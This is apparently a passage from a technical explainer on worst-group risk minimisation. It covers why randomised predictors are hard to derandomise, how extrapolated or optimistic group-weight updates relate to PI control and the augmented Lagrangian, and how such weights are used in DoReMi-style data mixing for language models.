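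The same instability can occur in any constrained problem. Minimising worst-group risk is equivalent to minimising a bound t subject to L_k(θ) ≤ t for every group, and the group weights are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. The Lagrangian is the objective plus each constraint's violation times its multiplier. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, point out that the Lagrangian can be strictly concave in some directions at a solution of the constrained problem, and gradient descent-ascent can't reach such a solution. Even when gradient descent-ascent can reach a solution, it often oscillates, and the model repeatedly satisfies and breaks the constraints. Extrapolating the group weights can remove both problems, as the next section explains.

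### Averaging the parameters

Averaging the models visited, which works for convex losses, does not help here. In the run above, the average of the first 37 settings of θ happens to be 0.495, close to the solution. After that, the run stays at θ = 1 and the average moves towards 1. By step 1,000 the average is 0.98 and the worst-group risk is almost 1.

The models from MinimaxFair alternate between θ = 0 and θ = 1, so averaging their parameters gives θ = 1/2, the best single model. Its worst-group risk is 0.75, whereas the mean risk of the alternating models is 0.5 for each group. The averaged model does worse because the losses are concave, and Jensen's inequality then implies that the risk at the average parameter is at least the average of the risks.

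The average lands on the best model only because the example is symmetrical. If we describe the same models by a parameter φ, with θ = φ², the end models are still φ = 0 and φ = 1, and a coin toss between them still gives each group a risk of 0.5. But their average is now φ = 1/2, which is the model θ = 1/4, with a worst-group risk of 0.9375. A neural network's parameters are an equally arbitrary description of what it does, so there is no general reason to expect the average of two good networks to be good. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), which trains models under similar constraints, notes that nonconvex methods often rely on randomisation for this reason.

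Averaging the networks' predictions is safer than averaging their parameters. Chen and colleagues prove that an ensemble, which averages the outputs of all T models, has a worst-group risk no higher than that of the randomised predictor if the loss is convex in the prediction. Cross-entropy and squared error meet this condition, however nonconvex they are in θ. The ensemble is deterministic but large, since the 416 rounds calculated earlier for MinimaxFair would mean 416 networks. The guarantee also covers only the predicted probabilities. It does not extend to yes-or-no decisions based on them, because the number of mistakes is not convex in the prediction.

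### Living with a randomised predictor

A randomised predictor may be hard to justify to the people it affects. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that two identical individuals can receive different predictions purely by chance, and that randomness makes a system harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. For example, the police could run the same photograph twice and get different lists of candidates.

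Drawing one model at the start and keeping it would make the predictions consistent, but it would lose the guarantee. In the two-group example, whichever model is drawn, one group has a risk of 1. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give a more extreme case with K groups and K classifiers. Each classifier is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. Drawing a classifier afresh for every prediction gives an error rate of 1/K in every group, but each classifier used alone has a worst-group error of 100%.

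In general, they show that with probability at least one half, a single predictor drawn from the randomised predictor has a worst-group error of at most 2K times the randomised predictor's bound, where K is the number of groups. With eight groups and a bound of 5%, this guarantees only that the error is at most 80% with probability at least one half.

A better way to make the random choice permanent is to toss a separate coin for each possible input and keep the result. If no input is common, the tosses average out within each group. In the two-group example, about half of each group would get the model θ = 0 and the rest would get θ = 1. Each group's risk would be close to 0.5, and the same input would always produce the same output. However, the result still uses two models, not a single setting of θ. The choice between them is also still arbitrary, since two people whose data differ in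 one trivial detail may get different models.

Noarov and Roth identify common inputs as the obstacle. If one input makes up a large share of a group, its single toss may move the group's risk, with too few other tosses to offset it.

### Why derandomising is hard

Larsen and colleagues prove that this obstacle can make a good deterministic classifier very hard to compute. In a small example, a classifier labels each of three inputs, x_1, x_2 and x_3, as + or −. Each pair of inputs has two groups, both with members split evenly between the two inputs. The correct label is always + in one group and always − in the other, so there are six groups in total.

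A classifier that gives the two inputs of a pair different labels is wrong about half of each of that pair's groups. If it gives both inputs the same label, it is wrong about everyone in one of the pair's two groups. With three inputs and two labels, some pair must share a label, so every deterministic classifier has a worst-group error of 100%. Tossing a coin to choose between "always +" and "always −" gives all six groups an error of 50%.

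The general proof replaces the pairs with arbitrary sets. It starts from discrepancy minimisation, a problem in which one has n sets of points and must label each point + or − so that every set is as evenly split as possible. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov had proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to tell whether a perfectly even split of every set exists or whether every labelling leaves some set unbalanced by at least a constant times √n. Larsen and colleagues turn each set into two groups, as above:

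1. If a perfect split exists, the corresponding classifier has an error of exactly 1/2 in every group.
2. If none exists, every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 + b/√n in some group, where b is a positive constant.
3. A learner that always came within a smaller margin than b/√n of the best classifier would therefore reveal which case holds, and so solve the NP-hard problem.

The theorem concerns classes of classifiers with VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Let n be the smallest of d, K and 1/ε, and suppose that one can quickly find n inputs that the class can label in every way, as one can for linear classifiers. If an algorithm outputs, with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic classifier whose worst-group error is within ε of the best in the class, then either its training time or its classifier's prediction time must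 grow faster than any polynomial in n. The proof assumes that BPP ≠ NP, roughly that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

This holds even if the learner knows every group's distribution and can solve any weighted problem quickly, so more data or a better fitting routine would not remove the difficulty of choosing one label for each input. Chen and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for choosing k items from a list, where finding a near-optimal single choice is NP-hard even though the losses are linear and an exact solution for any fixed weights is easy to compute.

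The hardness proof needs groups in which the same input is labelled differently. Larsen and colleagues show that the hardness disappears if each input has the same distribution of labels in every group, so that only the frequencies of inputs differ. Their algorithm starts from any randomised predictor and draws roughly 1/ε² further examples from each group, up to logarithmic factors. If one label is clearly more common for an input, the algorithm assigns that label. For each remaining input, it draws one model from the randomised predictor and always uses that model's prediction. These inputs are either rare or have nearly balanced labels, so no single draw can change a group's error much. The final classifier's worst-group error is within ε of the best possible, for any finite set of possible inputs.

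This condition is plausible for face recognition, where a photograph shows the same person whichever group it was drawn from. It is more doubtful for loan applications that omit group membership. Two applicants with identical forms may have different chances of repaying if their groups differ in something the form does not record.

For related guarantees, whether a deterministic predictor needs more data than a randomised one depends on the guarantee. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match outcome frequencies within every group. Noarov and Roth construct deterministic predictors that achieve it with no more data than the best randomised methods, up to logarithmic factors. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) does the same for predictors that must compete with the best model for each group, as long as the inputs have a computable order.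 In both settings the groups belong to one population, so an input has the same label distribution whichever group one considers. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that, even with this property, a deterministic predictor needs polynomially more data for another guarantee of this family.

### Fitting can be hard with only one group

All these results assume that the weighted fitting problem can be solved. For a nonconvex loss, that may be impossible in practice even when K = 1, where there are no weights to choose.

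Gradient descent can get stuck even when training a single artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies its inputs by the parameters w, adds up the results and applies an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. With the ReLU, the squared loss is (max(0, w) − 1)², which is zero at w = 1. For every negative w, the neuron outputs 0, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero, and gradient descent starting from w = −1 never moves.

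The answer is obvious with one example, but not with many examples and many inputs. Cao and colleagues summarise what has been proved about fitting such a neuron to minimise the mean squared loss. If the data can be arbitrary, it is NP-hard even to come within a constant factor of the minimum. If the d inputs follow a Gaussian distribution but the labels may contain arbitrary errors, coming within ε of the minimum takes time d^poly(1/ε), where poly(1/ε) is a polynomial in 1/ε. If the exponent were just 1/ε, 100 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1 would require on the order of 10²⁰ operations.

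The problem becomes tractable under mild conditions if some neuron fits the labels exactly or the label errors average to zero. Those are strong assumptions for social data, where no simple model is exactly right and errors may be systematic.

Hardness results rule out the general-purpose exact fitting routine that MinimaxFair's guarantee assumes, though they describe worst-case data, and large networks often train well on real data. The results also show why proving that training reaches a near-zero gradient is not enough. Cao and colleagues note that such a guarantee is too weak for learning even one neuron, and the neuron stuck at w = −1 meets it with a gradient of exactly zero.

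### What happened with heuristic fitting

In *Convergent Algorithms for (Relaxed) Minimax Fairness*, the first version of their work on MinimaxFair, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the fitting routine is not exact. One of their data sets has 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns. The task was to predict whether a client would open a term deposit, and the groups were 12 types of employment. The researchers tried two substitutes for minimising the number of mistakes.

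With logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy, MinimaxFair reached a worst-group error of 0.22, and the best-off group had an error of about 0.07. The paired regression classifier uses two linear regressions to estimate the loss from answering "yes" and from answering "no", then picks the answer with the lower estimated loss. With this classifier, all 12 groups had an error of about 0.29.

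The choice of heuristic raised the worst group's error by about a third and left every group with a higher error than the worst-off group had under the other heuristic. Both heuristics separate "yes" from "no" with a linear boundary, so the difference comes from how the models were fitted, not from what they can represent. A shortage of data can't explain it either, because Diana and colleagues report errors on the training data itself. The failure would be easy to miss because equal errors are a usual sign of a solution, so a user who saw 12 errors of 0.29 might conclude that the algorithm had succeeded.

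A second data set describes 395 pupils at two Portuguese schools, grouped by sex. Diana and colleagues varied the ceiling γ on each group's risk and plotted the average error against the worst-group error. If every fit were optimal, lowering the worst-group error would always raise the average. The cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises exactly, gave the smooth convex curve that the theory predicts. The path for the number of mistakes was "sporadic", and the average and worst-group errors often fell together, so the earlier fits were not optimal. On the bank data, by contrast, the two curves had similar shapes. Whether a convex substitute is good enough therefore depends on the data, and the guarantee for the substitute does not extend to the number of mistakes.

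### Creases in the worst-group risk

Instead of adjusting group weights gradually, an algorithm could lower Φ directly by always reducing the risk of whichever group is currently worst off. In the two-group example, this leads towards the best single model from almost any starting point. Group A is worse off when θ is above 1/2, and its gradient pushes θ down, while group B is worse off when θ is below 1/2, and its gradient pushes θ up. The duality gap doesn't matter here because the method never has to find the best model for fixed weights.

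The difficulty is the crease at θ = 1/2, where the slope of Φ jumps from −1 to 1. With steps of size 0.1, θ keeps crossing the crease and ends up oscillating between roughly 0.41 and 0.59, so the worst-group risk repeatedly rises to about 0.83. The oscillation dies out only if the steps shrink over time.

A crease also makes it hard to tell when to stop. For a smooth function, a small gradient suggests that the search is near a stationary point. In the example, the slope of Φ has magnitude close to 1 right beside the best model and shrinks to zero as θ approaches 0 or 1, where the worst-group risk is highest. An algorithm that stopped at the first small gradient would therefore pass over the best model and stop near one of the worst. Theorists instead measure progress on a smoothed version of Φ, which they obtain by adding a proximal term that penalises moving far from the current model.

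## Why are the group weights extrapolated?

In the two-group example, gradient descent-ascent drifts away from the best single model because that model is a local maximum of the weighted risk. Extrapolating the group weights, which means updating the model using weights moved further in the direction of their latest change, can stop the drift. A small extrapolation only slows it, but a large enough one makes the risk in effect curve upward around that model, so the updates move back towards it.

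### Two forms of one correction

The extrapolated weights are

λ̄_t = λ_t + β(λ_t − λ_{t−1}),

where β ≥ 0 sets the size of the push. Suppose a group's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.36. With β = 1, the model's next step uses 0.42. If the weight then rises only to 0.38, the step after that uses 0.40. The weight itself is still growing, but the group's influence on the model has already started to fall.

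The changes in the weights add up to zero, so the extrapolated weights still sum to one, but some can be negative. A weight that falls from 0.25 to 0.10 extrapolates to −0.05. Cao and colleagues use extrapolated weights in their group DRO algorithm and had to work around the loss of convexity that negative weights can cause in their proof.

An optimistic step builds the correction into the update of the weights. Let g_t be the gradient of the weighted risk F in the weights at the current model θ_t. The update is

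λ_{t+1} = λ_t + s g_t + ω(g_t − g_{t−1}),

where s is the ordinary step size for the weights and ω is the optimism coefficient. The last term adds ω times the latest change in the gradient.

The two forms are closely related. If the weights follow the plain rule λ_{t+1} = λ_t + s g_t, their latest change is s g_t, so the extrapolated weights are λ̄_{t+1} = λ_{t+1} + βs g_t. Subtracting the same expression for the step before gives

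λ̄_{t+1} − λ̄_t = s g_t + βs(g_t − g_{t−1}).

The extrapolated weights therefore follow the optimistic rule with ω = βs, apart from any projection back onto the simplex.

With exponential updates, the optimistic term goes inside the exponent. Each weight λ_k is multiplied by

exp(s L_k(θ_t) + ω[L_k(θ_t) − L_k(θ_{t−1})])

and then divided by the total. These weights always stay positive, so this version is similar to extrapolating the weights but not identical.

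### Where the idea comes from

Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa studied gradient descent-ascent in the 1950s. In 1976 Korpelevich, in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, pointed out that the gradient method converges for the most important minimisation problems, but for saddle points only under very strict conditions. The extragradient method therefore takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with those gradients. This doubles the number of gradient evaluations. Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, avoided the extra evaluations by reusing gradients from the previous step, which leads to the optimistic update.

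Chambolle and Pock's 2011 primal-dual method extrapolates one player's variables instead of gradients. It applies to objectives that, apart from a separate term for each player, are linear in each player's variables when the other's are fixed. The gradient is then linear in the other player's variables, so extrapolating the variables or the gradient gives the same step. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2026), in *Efficient Methods for Min-Max Optimization with Dual-Linear Coupling*, describe gradient extrapolation as the generalisation to other problems. They study objectives that, like F, are linear only in the dual variable, but they assume that every group's loss is convex.

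Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, gave the method a different justification. A player who can predict the next gradient can act on it in advance, and the last gradient is often a good prediction. They proved that two players who use such a method, closely related to exponential weights, approach the solution of a finite zero-sum matrix game at the rate (log T)/T over T rounds, while the regret bounds for ordinary exponential updates shrink like 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, (ln T)/T is about 0.0009 and 1/√T is 0.01, ignoring constants.

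Boţ, Csetnek and Sedlmayer (2021), in *An accelerated minimax algorithm for convex-concave saddle point problems*, applied the optimistic step to group weights on the simplex. They proved that, with convex losses, the successive models and weights converge to a solution, not only their averages. They tried the algorithm on 270 heart-disease records grouped by sex. Test accuracy for men, the worse-off group, was 81.2% with the min-max objective and 80.3% with average-loss training, a difference of two patients out of 270 over the five test sets. Accuracy for women was the same. Boţ and colleagues used their algorithm for both objectives, so the comparison does not show whether the optimistic step helped.

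Their theory requires β to be at most 1. A β in this range is enough to stop the circling that occurs with convex losses, but an arch can require a much larger β.

### How the correction acts as a brake

With two groups and a weight λ on group A, the gradient of F in λ is the gap between the group risks, L_A − L_B. Plain gradient ascent adds s times this gap to λ, so the weight on A keeps rising as long as A is worse off, even if A's loss is falling quickly. When the two risks are equal, the weight is too high, so the model continues to favour A, and B becomes the worst-off group.

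The optimistic term depends on how much the gap has changed since the previous step. The table uses an assumed previous gap of 0.10, with s = 0.1 and ω = 1.

| Gap now | Change in λ, plain ascent | Change in λ, optimistic ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | +0.0120 | +0.0320 |
| 0.095 | +0.0095 | +0.0045 |
| 0.08 | +0.0080 | −0.0120 |
| −0.02 | −0.0020 | −0.1220 |

Group A's weight rises faster than under plain ascent if A is falling further behind, and more slowly if A is gradually catching up. If the gap shrinks by more than a fraction s/(s + ω) in one step, here 9.1%, the weight falls even though A is still worse off. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien compare the optimistic term to a brake for this reason.

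Engineers call this rule proportional-integral (PI) control. A PI controller sets its output from the accumulated past error (the integral part) and the current error (the proportional part). Here the error is the gap in risk, so the plain weight λ is the integral part and ω(L_A − L_B) is the proportional part. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to the Lagrange multipliers of constrained neural networks, and optionally smooths the proportional part with a moving average.

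Ordinary momentum often speeds up the training of a single model, but it is a poor choice for the group weights. With momentum, a weight that has been rising tends to keep rising. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that positive momentum is a PI controller with a negative proportional part. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the proportional coefficient is −9 times the integral one. The weight therefore rises more when the gap is closing and less when it is widening.

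### Damping the two-group example

The group risks in the example were L_A(θ) = 2θ − θ² and L_B(θ) = 1 − θ², and the best single model was θ = 1/2 with equal weights. Each training step now has two parts:

1. Update the weight on group A by λ ← λ + s(L_A − L_B), where L_A − L_B = 2θ − 1.
2. Move the model by one gradient step of size η, using the weight λ + ω(L_A − L_B) in place of λ.

As before, let u and v be the distances of θ and λ from 1/2. The two parts become

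v ← v + 2su, then u ← u − 2η(v + 2ωu − u).

The group risks are quadratic, so these equations are exact for as long as θ and λ stay between 0 and 1. One full step multiplies the pair (u, v) by a matrix whose eigenvalues have the product

1 + 2η(1 − 2ω).

For the errors to die out, both eigenvalues must have magnitude below 1. Their product must therefore be below 1, which requires ω > 1/2. This is also sufficient if the model's steps are small enough, and the exact condition on them is η(2ω + s − 1) < 1. The table gives the factor by which the error eventually changes at each step when η = s = 0.1.

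| ω | β = ω/s | Factor per step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.095 | spirals outwards |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.077 | spirals outwards |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.000 | circles without settling |
| 1 | 10 | 0.894 | spirals inwards |
| 1.4 | 14 | 0.800 | settles without circling |
| 5 | 50 | 0.978 | settles slowly |
| 6 | 60 | 1.222 | θ overshoots further each time |

Without the correction, the error grows by about 9.5% a step. In the previous section's run, which started at θ = 0.520, θ had reached 1 by step 37. With ω = 1, the error shrinks by about 10.6% a step. From the same start, θ is 0.494 after 12 steps and 0.5004 after 24.

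Plain one-step extrapolation (β = 1) barely helps, because ω = s = 0.1 and the error still grows by 7.7% a step. Stabilising the example with β = 1 would require a dual step s above 0.5. Practitioners keep s small because they can only estimate the group losses from minibatches, so they need to choose ω separately from s. The algorithm of Cao and colleagues has β ≤ 1, but without a penalty on the weights its dual step eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps, which raises the equivalent ω. Their guarantee relies on special properties of a single neuron, not on this calculation.

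Extrapolation can free a stuck run. The earlier run ended with θ = 1 and λ = 1, where group A's risk has a zero gradient. With ω = 1, the extrapolated weight is 2 on group A and −1 on group B. The negative weight pushes the model towards a higher loss for B, which moves θ from 1 to 0.8 in one step, and the run then settles at θ = 1/2. θ would stay at 1 if the extrapolated weights were clipped to be nonnegative, or if the run used the optimistic exponential update, whose weights are never negative. Both methods can be stable near the solution and still fail from a bad starting point.

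### The arch becomes a bowl

The threshold of 1/2 has a simple explanation. Adding ω(L_A − L_B) to group A's weight, and subtracting it from group B's, adds the following term to the model's gradient:

ω(L_A − L_B)(∇L_A − ∇L_B).

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of (ω/2)(L_A − L_B)², a quadratic penalty on the difference between the group risks. A model that takes gradient steps with extrapolated weights is therefore reducing F plus this penalty. In the example with equal weights,

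F = 0.75 − u² and F + (ω/2)(L_A − L_B)² = 0.75 + (2ω − 1)u².

The first function curves down from a maximum at the best single model. Whenever ω > 1/2, the second curves up from a minimum at the same point. The penalty is zero when the risks are equal, so the risks at this minimum are the same as before.

Optimisation researchers have used this penalty since 1969. For a problem that asks for the lowest f(x) subject to h(x) = 0, the Lagrangian is f(x) + μh(x), where μ is the multiplier. The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty with coefficient c:

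f(x) + μh(x) + (c/2)h(x)².

The example has this form because its weighted risk can be written as F = L_B + λ(L_A − L_B), the Lagrangian for minimising L_B subject to L_A − L_B = 0, with multiplier λ.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove the link in general for equality constraints. Gradient descent on x combined with optimistic ascent on the multipliers visits the same points x as gradient descent-ascent on the augmented Lagrangian if ω = c, the coefficient is constant and the starting multipliers match. The proof follows the steps above. The augmented Lagrangian's gradient in x uses the effective multiplier μ_t + c h(x_t). If μ_t follows plain ascent with step size s, this effective multiplier changes by s h(x_t) + c[h(x_t) − h(x_{t−1})], which is the optimistic update. Both methods therefore use the same gradients, so the result also holds when Adam or another first-order optimiser trains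 the model.

### From constraints back to groups

Worst-group training has inequality constraints instead, because it minimises a bound t subject to L_k(θ) ≤ t for every group. The Lagrangian is

t + λ_1(L_1 − t) + … + λ_K(L_K − t) = F(θ, λ) + t(1 − λ_1 − … − λ_K).

At a solution, the derivative with respect to t must be zero, so the multipliers sum to one and can serve as group weights. Optimistic ascent gives group k the effective weight λ_k + ω(L_k − t), up to projection. This raises the weight of a group if L_k is above the common level t and lowers it if L_k is below t. In the two-group example, the penalty is then half as strong for the same ω, so the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1.

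For inequalities, the optimistic method and the augmented Lagrangian no longer visit the same points, because they set negative multipliers to zero at different stages. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a weaker equivalence, that both methods are stable at the same solutions when ω = c. They also show that if ω is large enough and the steps are small enough, every strict local solution of the constrained problem becomes stable, and training that starts nearby approaches it with the error shrinking by a constant factor. No other stationary point is stable.

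The proof needs regularity conditions, including that every constraint that holds with equality has a positive multiplier. For groups, this means that any group tied for the highest risk must have positive weight. The result is also local. Training must start near the solution, which may be only the best model in its neighbourhood.

In group DRO, the weights always sum to one and usually change by exponential updates. No theorem of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien covers that combination, so the claim that their result carries over is an inference, though the two-group example supports it. A small exponential step changes λ by about λ(1 − λ) times as much as a plain step with the same step size. With equal weights the factor is 1/4, so the optimistic exponential update is stable for small steps when ω exceeds 2 instead of 1/2. If the solution gave one group a weight of 0.1, the factor would be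 only 0.09. Exponential updates may therefore need a larger ω when a group has little weight at the solution.

### Only one gradient step at a time

Extrapolating the weights is no longer equivalent to adding the penalty if the model takes several steps between weight updates. The penalty's gradient depends on the current gap in risk, but the extrapolated weights depend on the gap at the last update. From the second step onwards, the model is descending the original arch-shaped objective with fixed weights.

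If the example starts again from θ = 0.520 and equal weights, with ω = 1 and η = s = 0.1, the first extrapolated weight on group A is 0.544. One model step with this weight moves θ to 0.515, closer to the solution. Ten steps with the same weight move θ to 0.395, more than five times as far from the solution as it was at the start.

Newton's method fails for a similar reason. It uses both the gradient and the curvature of the function, but extrapolated weights reproduce only the penalty's gradient. The curvature in the example is still −2, so a Newton step moves toward a maximum. For both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend adding the penalty to the objective explicitly, so that its gradient stays correct however many steps the model takes.

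### Experiments

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien tested the exact equivalence on a problem with one variable, minimising x²/2 subject to eˣ = e. From x = 2, the optimistic method and the augmented Lagrangian followed identical paths to the solution x = 1, even though their stored multipliers differed. This result confirms the algebra but is not a hard test of stability, because the Lagrangian is flat at the solution rather than arched. The multiplier there is −1/e, which gives a second derivative of 1 − 1 = 0.

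Sohrabi and colleagues ran the larger experiments, keeping the model's optimiser the same and changing only the rule for updating the multipliers. On a small convex problem, training a support vector machine to separate two species of iris, every rule that did not diverge gave perfect classification. Only PI control with a proportional coefficient of at least 1 brought the multipliers to their correct values. With gradient ascent, Adam, and positive or negative momentum, the multipliers kept oscillating or diverged.

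They also trained an image classifier with a limit of 30% on the density of each layer, which is roughly the share of its connections that remain in use. A rule that slows the pruning too late removes more connections than necessary and makes the network less accurate.

| Rule for the multipliers | Density relative to the limit, in points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −27.8 to −5.2 | 84.1% |
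| Positive momentum (0.3) | −26.3 to −2.3 | 82.5% |
| Negative momentum (−0.5) | −26.5 to −7.9 | 83.6% |
| Ascent, reset to zero once satisfied | 0.0 to +1.2 | 85.3% |
| PI control | −1.7 to +0.1 | 86.2% |

In worst-group training, the equivalent of excessive pruning would be to keep lowering one group's loss after another group had become worse off. This experiment used a nonconvex network, so its result is relevant to group weights, although it involved no demographic groups.

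In their fairness experiment, they trained a small neural network on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark from US census records, and required the rate of positive predictions in each of ten groups defined by race and gender to match the overall rate. Without constraints, the largest deviation was 20%. Gradient ascent and smoothed PI control both reduced it to about 1.7%, but PI control did so faster and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. The constraint equalises prediction rates but does not limit the worst-off group's loss, so the experiment shows only that PI control can handle multipliers attached to groups.

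Cao and colleagues tested extrapolated group weights on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with sources of training text as the groups. They replaced the exponential update in an existing training method with their own, which combines extrapolation with a KL penalty. After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.9%, compared with 48.9% for the existing method. About two thirds of the gain came from one reading-comprehension task, BoolQ, and without it the average improvement is about 0.3 points. The experiment cannot separate the effects of extrapolation and the penalty, and average accuracy over tasks does not measure performance on the worst-off group.

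### The cost of a large ω

The necessary ω is not known in advance, because it depends on the curvature at a solution that training has not yet found. Choosing a very large ω would make more solutions stable and remove the oscillations. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the path near a solution stops circling when ω is above some finite threshold, which is 1.4 in the example with η = s = 0.1.

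Beyond it, progress slows. The penalty holds the two group risks almost equal, and since the gap between them drives the weights, the weights hardly move. At ω = 5 they cover only about 2.2% of the remaining distance in each step, compared with 20% at ω = 1.4. The penalty also makes the bowl so steep in θ that the model's step size η is almost too large, and above ω = 5.45 training diverges. A smaller η would restore stability but slow the model down. This combination of a steep direction and a nearly flat one is called ill-conditioning, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that it worsens without limit as ω grows.

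A large ω also amplifies noise. Suppose a minibatch estimate of the gap L_A − L_B is wrong by 0.1. With s = 0.1, plain ascent moves the weight by 0.01 too much. Adding extrapolation with ω = 1 raises the error in the weight used for the model's step to 0.11. In the Adult experiment, PI control without smoothing made the multipliers unstable, even though Sohrabi and colleagues updated them only once per pass through the data and measured the constraints on the whole training set. The version that worked used a moving average that gave each new measurement a weight of 1%. Group DRO usually updates its weights from single minibatches, which are noisier.

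In practice, one can start with a moderate ω and raise it only when necessary. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien took this schedule from the augmented Lagrangian method. At each step of their one-variable problem, they doubled ω unless the constraint violation had fallen by at least 1% or was already below 0.01. The multiplier overshot less than with a fixed ω, and x reached the solution without overshooting it. With noisy group losses, the same test could fail by chance and cause ω to double needlessly, so the losses would need smoothing first.

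## Why extrapolate the weights and not the model?

Cao and colleagues extrapolate the group weights, but an algorithm could extrapolate the model instead. It would push the parameters further along their latest change,

θ̄_t = θ_t + β(θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

then measure the group losses at θ̄_t and use them to update the weights. An earlier single-neuron algorithm, which three of the same researchers helped to design, extrapolated the model.

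In the two-group example, both choices produce the same sequence of models. The gap between the group risks is 2θ − 1, which is linear in θ, so the gap at θ̄_t equals the current gap plus β times its latest change. Adding s times this gap to the weight is the optimistic update with ω = βs. Extrapolating the model therefore stops the drift under the same condition, ω > 1/2. With s = 0.1, β must exceed 5, so the algorithm would have to measure the losses more than five steps ahead of the current model. A neural network's losses are not linear over such a distance, and training might never reach the extrapolated model. In a large model, extrapolating θ also takes far more computing resources than extrapolating the group weights.

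### Memory and computation

An algorithm must store a quantity's previous value to extrapolate it. At 4 bytes per number, this takes 5.2 GB for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 bytes for six group weights.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Training such a model therefore already takes 20.8 GB for the parameters, the current gradient and these averages. Another copy of the parameters would add a quarter of that, 5.2 GB, and a GPU with 80 GB of memory has room for it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, however, the extra copy would take 400 GB, the entire memory of five such GPUs.

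Extrapolating the weights also takes less computation than extrapolating the model. A training step has a forward pass, which computes the losses, and a backward pass, which computes their gradients with respect to θ. The derivative of the weighted risk F with respect to λ_k is the loss L_k(θ), which the forward pass has already computed. Updating the multipliers therefore needs no extra backward pass, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien point out for constraints in general. Measuring the losses at an extrapolated model takes a second forward pass, which adds roughly a third to the computation in a step.

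In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) timed an update of three group weights. Their rule is more elaborate than extrapolation, but it took 0.039 milliseconds per training step of about 750 seconds.

The extragradient method requires the most computation because its trial step needs a second backward pass. It must also store a copy of the starting parameters. Popov's version needs no second pass but must store the previous gradient, which has as many entries as the model has parameters.

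| Method | Extra memory (1.3 billion parameters, 6 groups) | Extra passes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate the weights | 24 bytes | none |
| Extrapolate the model | 5.2 GB | one forward |
| Extragradient | 5.2 GB | one forward, one backward |
| Popov's method | 5.2 GB | none |

The second gradient does not even stabilise the two-group example. With steps of 0.1 for both players, the extragradient method still increases the error by about 10% at each step. Its trial point is only one step ahead, which is also why one-step extrapolation of the weights was too weak.

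### Compatibility with Adam

Adam divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient, which gives each parameter its own step size. With this update, it isn't obvious where to apply an optimistic correction to the model's gradient, which would replace g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}.

If the correction enters before Adam's averaging, the first average smooths much of it away, while the second average grows, which shrinks the steps. If it enters after the division, the optimiser must store its previous rescaled step and correct that instead of the gradient. These are different algorithms, and Cao and colleagues say it is unclear how to combine extrapolation of the model with Adam. The correction also adds noise. If the errors of successive minibatch gradients are independent, 2g_t − g_{t−1} has five times the variance of g_t.

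Extrapolating the group weights avoids the question, because Adam still receives the gradient of a weighted loss. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien consider this important in deep learning, where teams tune their training pipelines to a task and do not want to change them to handle a few multipliers.

Extrapolating only the weights has less theoretical support. Most convergence results for optimistic methods concern algorithms that correct both players, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explain that these results do not cover correcting the multipliers alone. Negative extrapolated weights are also a practical problem, because many systems apply the weights by drawing more or less data from each group. These systems cannot draw a negative amount of data, so they must clip negative weights to zero. Clipping can keep a stuck run from recovering, as in the two-group example.

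### Choosing the training text for language models

Developers have used group weights at large scale mainly to choose the text that language models train on. The groups are domains, such as web pages, code and encyclopedia articles, and the weights set how much the model learns from each.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced a method with three stages:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way.
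2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, and average its domain weights over the run.
3. Draw a new data set with the averaged weights, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The second stage uses the excess loss, the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's. Some text is hard for any model to predict, and using raw losses would concentrate training on it. Suppose legal text has a loss of 3.0 against a reference of 2.9, and code has 1.5 against 1.1. Starting from equal weights with η = 1, one exponential update on the raw losses gives legal text a weight of 0.82. The same update on the excess losses gives legal text 0.43 and code 0.57, because code has more room for improvement.

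This correction has a serious drawback for demographic groups. If the reference model fits a small group poorly, that group's reference loss is high, so a proxy that fits the group equally poorly has no excess loss. The rule then treats the group's high loss as if it were unavoidable.

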